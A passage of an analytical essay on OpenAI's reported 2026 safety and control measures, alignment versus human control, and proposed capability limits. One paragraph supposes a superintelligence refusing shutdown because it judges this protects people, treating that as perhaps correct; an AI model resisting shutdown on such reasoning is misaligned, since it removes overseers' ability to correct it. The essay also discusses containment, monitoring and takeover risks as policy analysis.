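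These decisions are better evidence of how seriously OpenAI takes the problem than its 2023 pledge was, because OpenAI had to give something up and outsiders could see whether it had kept its word. They are still fairly small. The September pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume. The pause also began after a containment failure, whereas the promise in *An Alien Mind* would matter most if OpenAI stopped before one.

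On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for deciding when training may go ahead. The paper proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement learning run with a leading model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration, since each more capable model may behave in new ways. AI developers have no theory comparable to the one aircraft engineers use, who can test a wing until it breaks and know roughly how the next one will behave.

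OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes further changes. The company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A model must pass one review before OpenAI's staff can use it and another before the public can. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

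Most of these measures limit what a badly aligned model can do rather than make it better aligned. This is sensible when nobody knows how to guarantee alignment, and it fills a gap in OpenAI's 2023 argument, which hardly considered ways to control a system other than aligning it. But the measures work best against systems that people can still outthink. In 35 seconds, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could do four days of human thinking, and the 35 seconds start only after a person or program has noticed the problem and given the order.

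OpenAI has begun to let outsiders check some of this work. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a September statement in which Altman promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. Two months later, the company announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations can publish their findings independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. This should make it much harder for OpenAI to hide a broken commitment than it was in 2023, when readers had to depend on anonymous sources.

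### Would perfect alignment be enough?

In their post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that even if people built perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). If so, the problem would be harder than OpenAI had described it in 2023. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also lists being aligned with human intent and being subject to human control as separate requirements.

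A system may want what people want even if people can't understand or correct it. Parents, for instance, usually want what is good for a two-year-old, but the child doesn't control them. If the child demands to play with a knife, they will refuse. Similarly, a superintelligence that cared about people might refuse to be switched off because it had concluded, perhaps correctly, that switching it off would harm them.

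Someone could object that such a system isn't perfectly aligned, since people want to stay in charge and a perfectly aligned system would respect that by explaining its plans and stopping when told to. This is a good objection, and the claim does depend partly on what "perfectly aligned" means. But even a completely obedient system could leave people with very little control if they did not understand what they were deciding. Suppose it gives a government a plan for the economy that consists of 50,000 connected decisions. The ministers can reject the plan, but they can't tell whether they should, and every plan they have rejected before has turned out to be better than their own. They will probably approve it, so the system will be making the decisions even though the ministers can still say no.

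If a system were perfect, this might do no harm. People already follow advice they can't check, as when a patient takes a drug without knowing any chemistry. But the patient relies on other people who understand the drug and can withdraw it if it proves dangerous. With a superintelligence, there might be no such people.

The main reason to want control as well as alignment is that people can't be sure they have succeeded at alignment. Suppose developers are 95% sure that a system has good values, and that if it doesn't, people who can understand and correct it will fix the problem four times out of five. The chance of an uncorrected failure falls from 5% to 1%. If the system is so far beyond them that they would catch only one failure in five, the chance is 4%, four times as high even though the alignment work is equally good.

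People also change their minds about what is right. A system that perfectly served the values of the British Parliament in 1750 would have protected the slave trade, and might still be protecting it if nobody could correct the system. A better system would account for how people's values might develop, but people in 1750 could not have checked whether it was doing so correctly.

Control is also dangerous, because whoever can correct a system can also misuse it. If one company or government could rewrite the values of a superintelligence, everyone else would depend on that company or government's good character. Pachocki mentions this danger when he warns that a few people with a large computer could soon do what once took thousands of experts. So neither property is enough by itself. A system that anyone in charge can redirect is safe only if the people in charge are trustworthy and accountable.

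Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, has also warned that an AI takeover is only part of the danger. In *My views on “doom”*, a post from April 2023, he put the probability of a takeover at 22% and the probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He called these numbers best guesses rather than the results of a calibrated model. If they are roughly right, preventing AI takeover entirely would still leave more than half of the danger.

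Altman and Brockman's claim is compatible with using an AI safely without understanding everything about it. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI with strange motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He treats influence over an AI's motives and influence over its options as separate safeguards. A bank, for example, doesn't need to know everything that motivates its cashiers if none of them can open the vault alone. It is reasonable to hope that this approach will work for the AI systems that people might use to make the next generation safer, but it is much harder to rely on for a system that can find options its designers never thought of.

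In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks whether AI companies' plans amount to letting well-meaning AI systems take charge of the world. He concludes that most of the companies' leaders don't want this but have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. Altman and Brockman in effect propose something in between, building superintelligence but limiting how far it gets ahead of people.

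### Limits without a number

Under the November post's two principles, there would be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers would have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it, and that they think every leading company should be willing to say the same.

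OpenAI had already raised the idea of shared limits in early 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. Rediff (2025) reported that OpenAI was urging leading companies to agree on shared safety principles. The limits suggested in 2023 would slow progress but, on their own, still let the gap between AI and people grow without end. The new limits concern how large that gap becomes.

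OpenAI has also proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Pachocki wrote that publishing the company's scores would help its competitors, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Perplexity has one clear advantage over the amount of compute as a basis for limits because it reflects gains from more efficient training. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase made this point and said that such gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

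But companies could get around a limit on perplexity by training models more heavily to reason at length, which perplexity doesn't measure. The proposed limits also concern how far a model is ahead of people, which perplexity can't show without a human score. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that the difficulty of comparing different companies' scores matters less at first, because changes between one company's own models are already informative.

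The proposal lacks most of what it would need to work as a rule. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They give no timetable either. Downes (2026), whose commentary *People must remain in control of the future* shares the post's title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as if nobody at OpenAI could do anything about it.

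OpenAI answers that a company that slows down alone will fall behind less careful ones. Suppose two companies are level and one pauses for three months to improve its safeguards. The other gains a three-month lead and may attract the first company's customers and researchers. The world still gets the more capable system on almost the same date, but from the company that didn't pause. If both pause, neither loses its place and both have time to make their systems safer. In September, Altman also asked the UN Security Council for shared standards between countries, since an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

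This is a good reason to want shared rules, but it doesn't explain why the proposal contains no numbers. OpenAI could have named the perplexity score at which it would stop if its main competitors promised to do the same. On the same day, Anthropic made two specific commitments without waiting for anyone else. Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it to help build better ones. Amodei admits that two weeks is not long, but outsiders can tell whether the company has waited.

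Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Monitoring fits their claim about control better than perplexity does, because people can't reliably correct a model they can't monitor. This threshold could also restrict OpenAI quite soon, since Pachocki wrote in September that the company could rely less and less on its main method of monitoring. But until OpenAI says how unreliable monitoring must become before a company has to stop, it can decide that its own models haven't reached that point.
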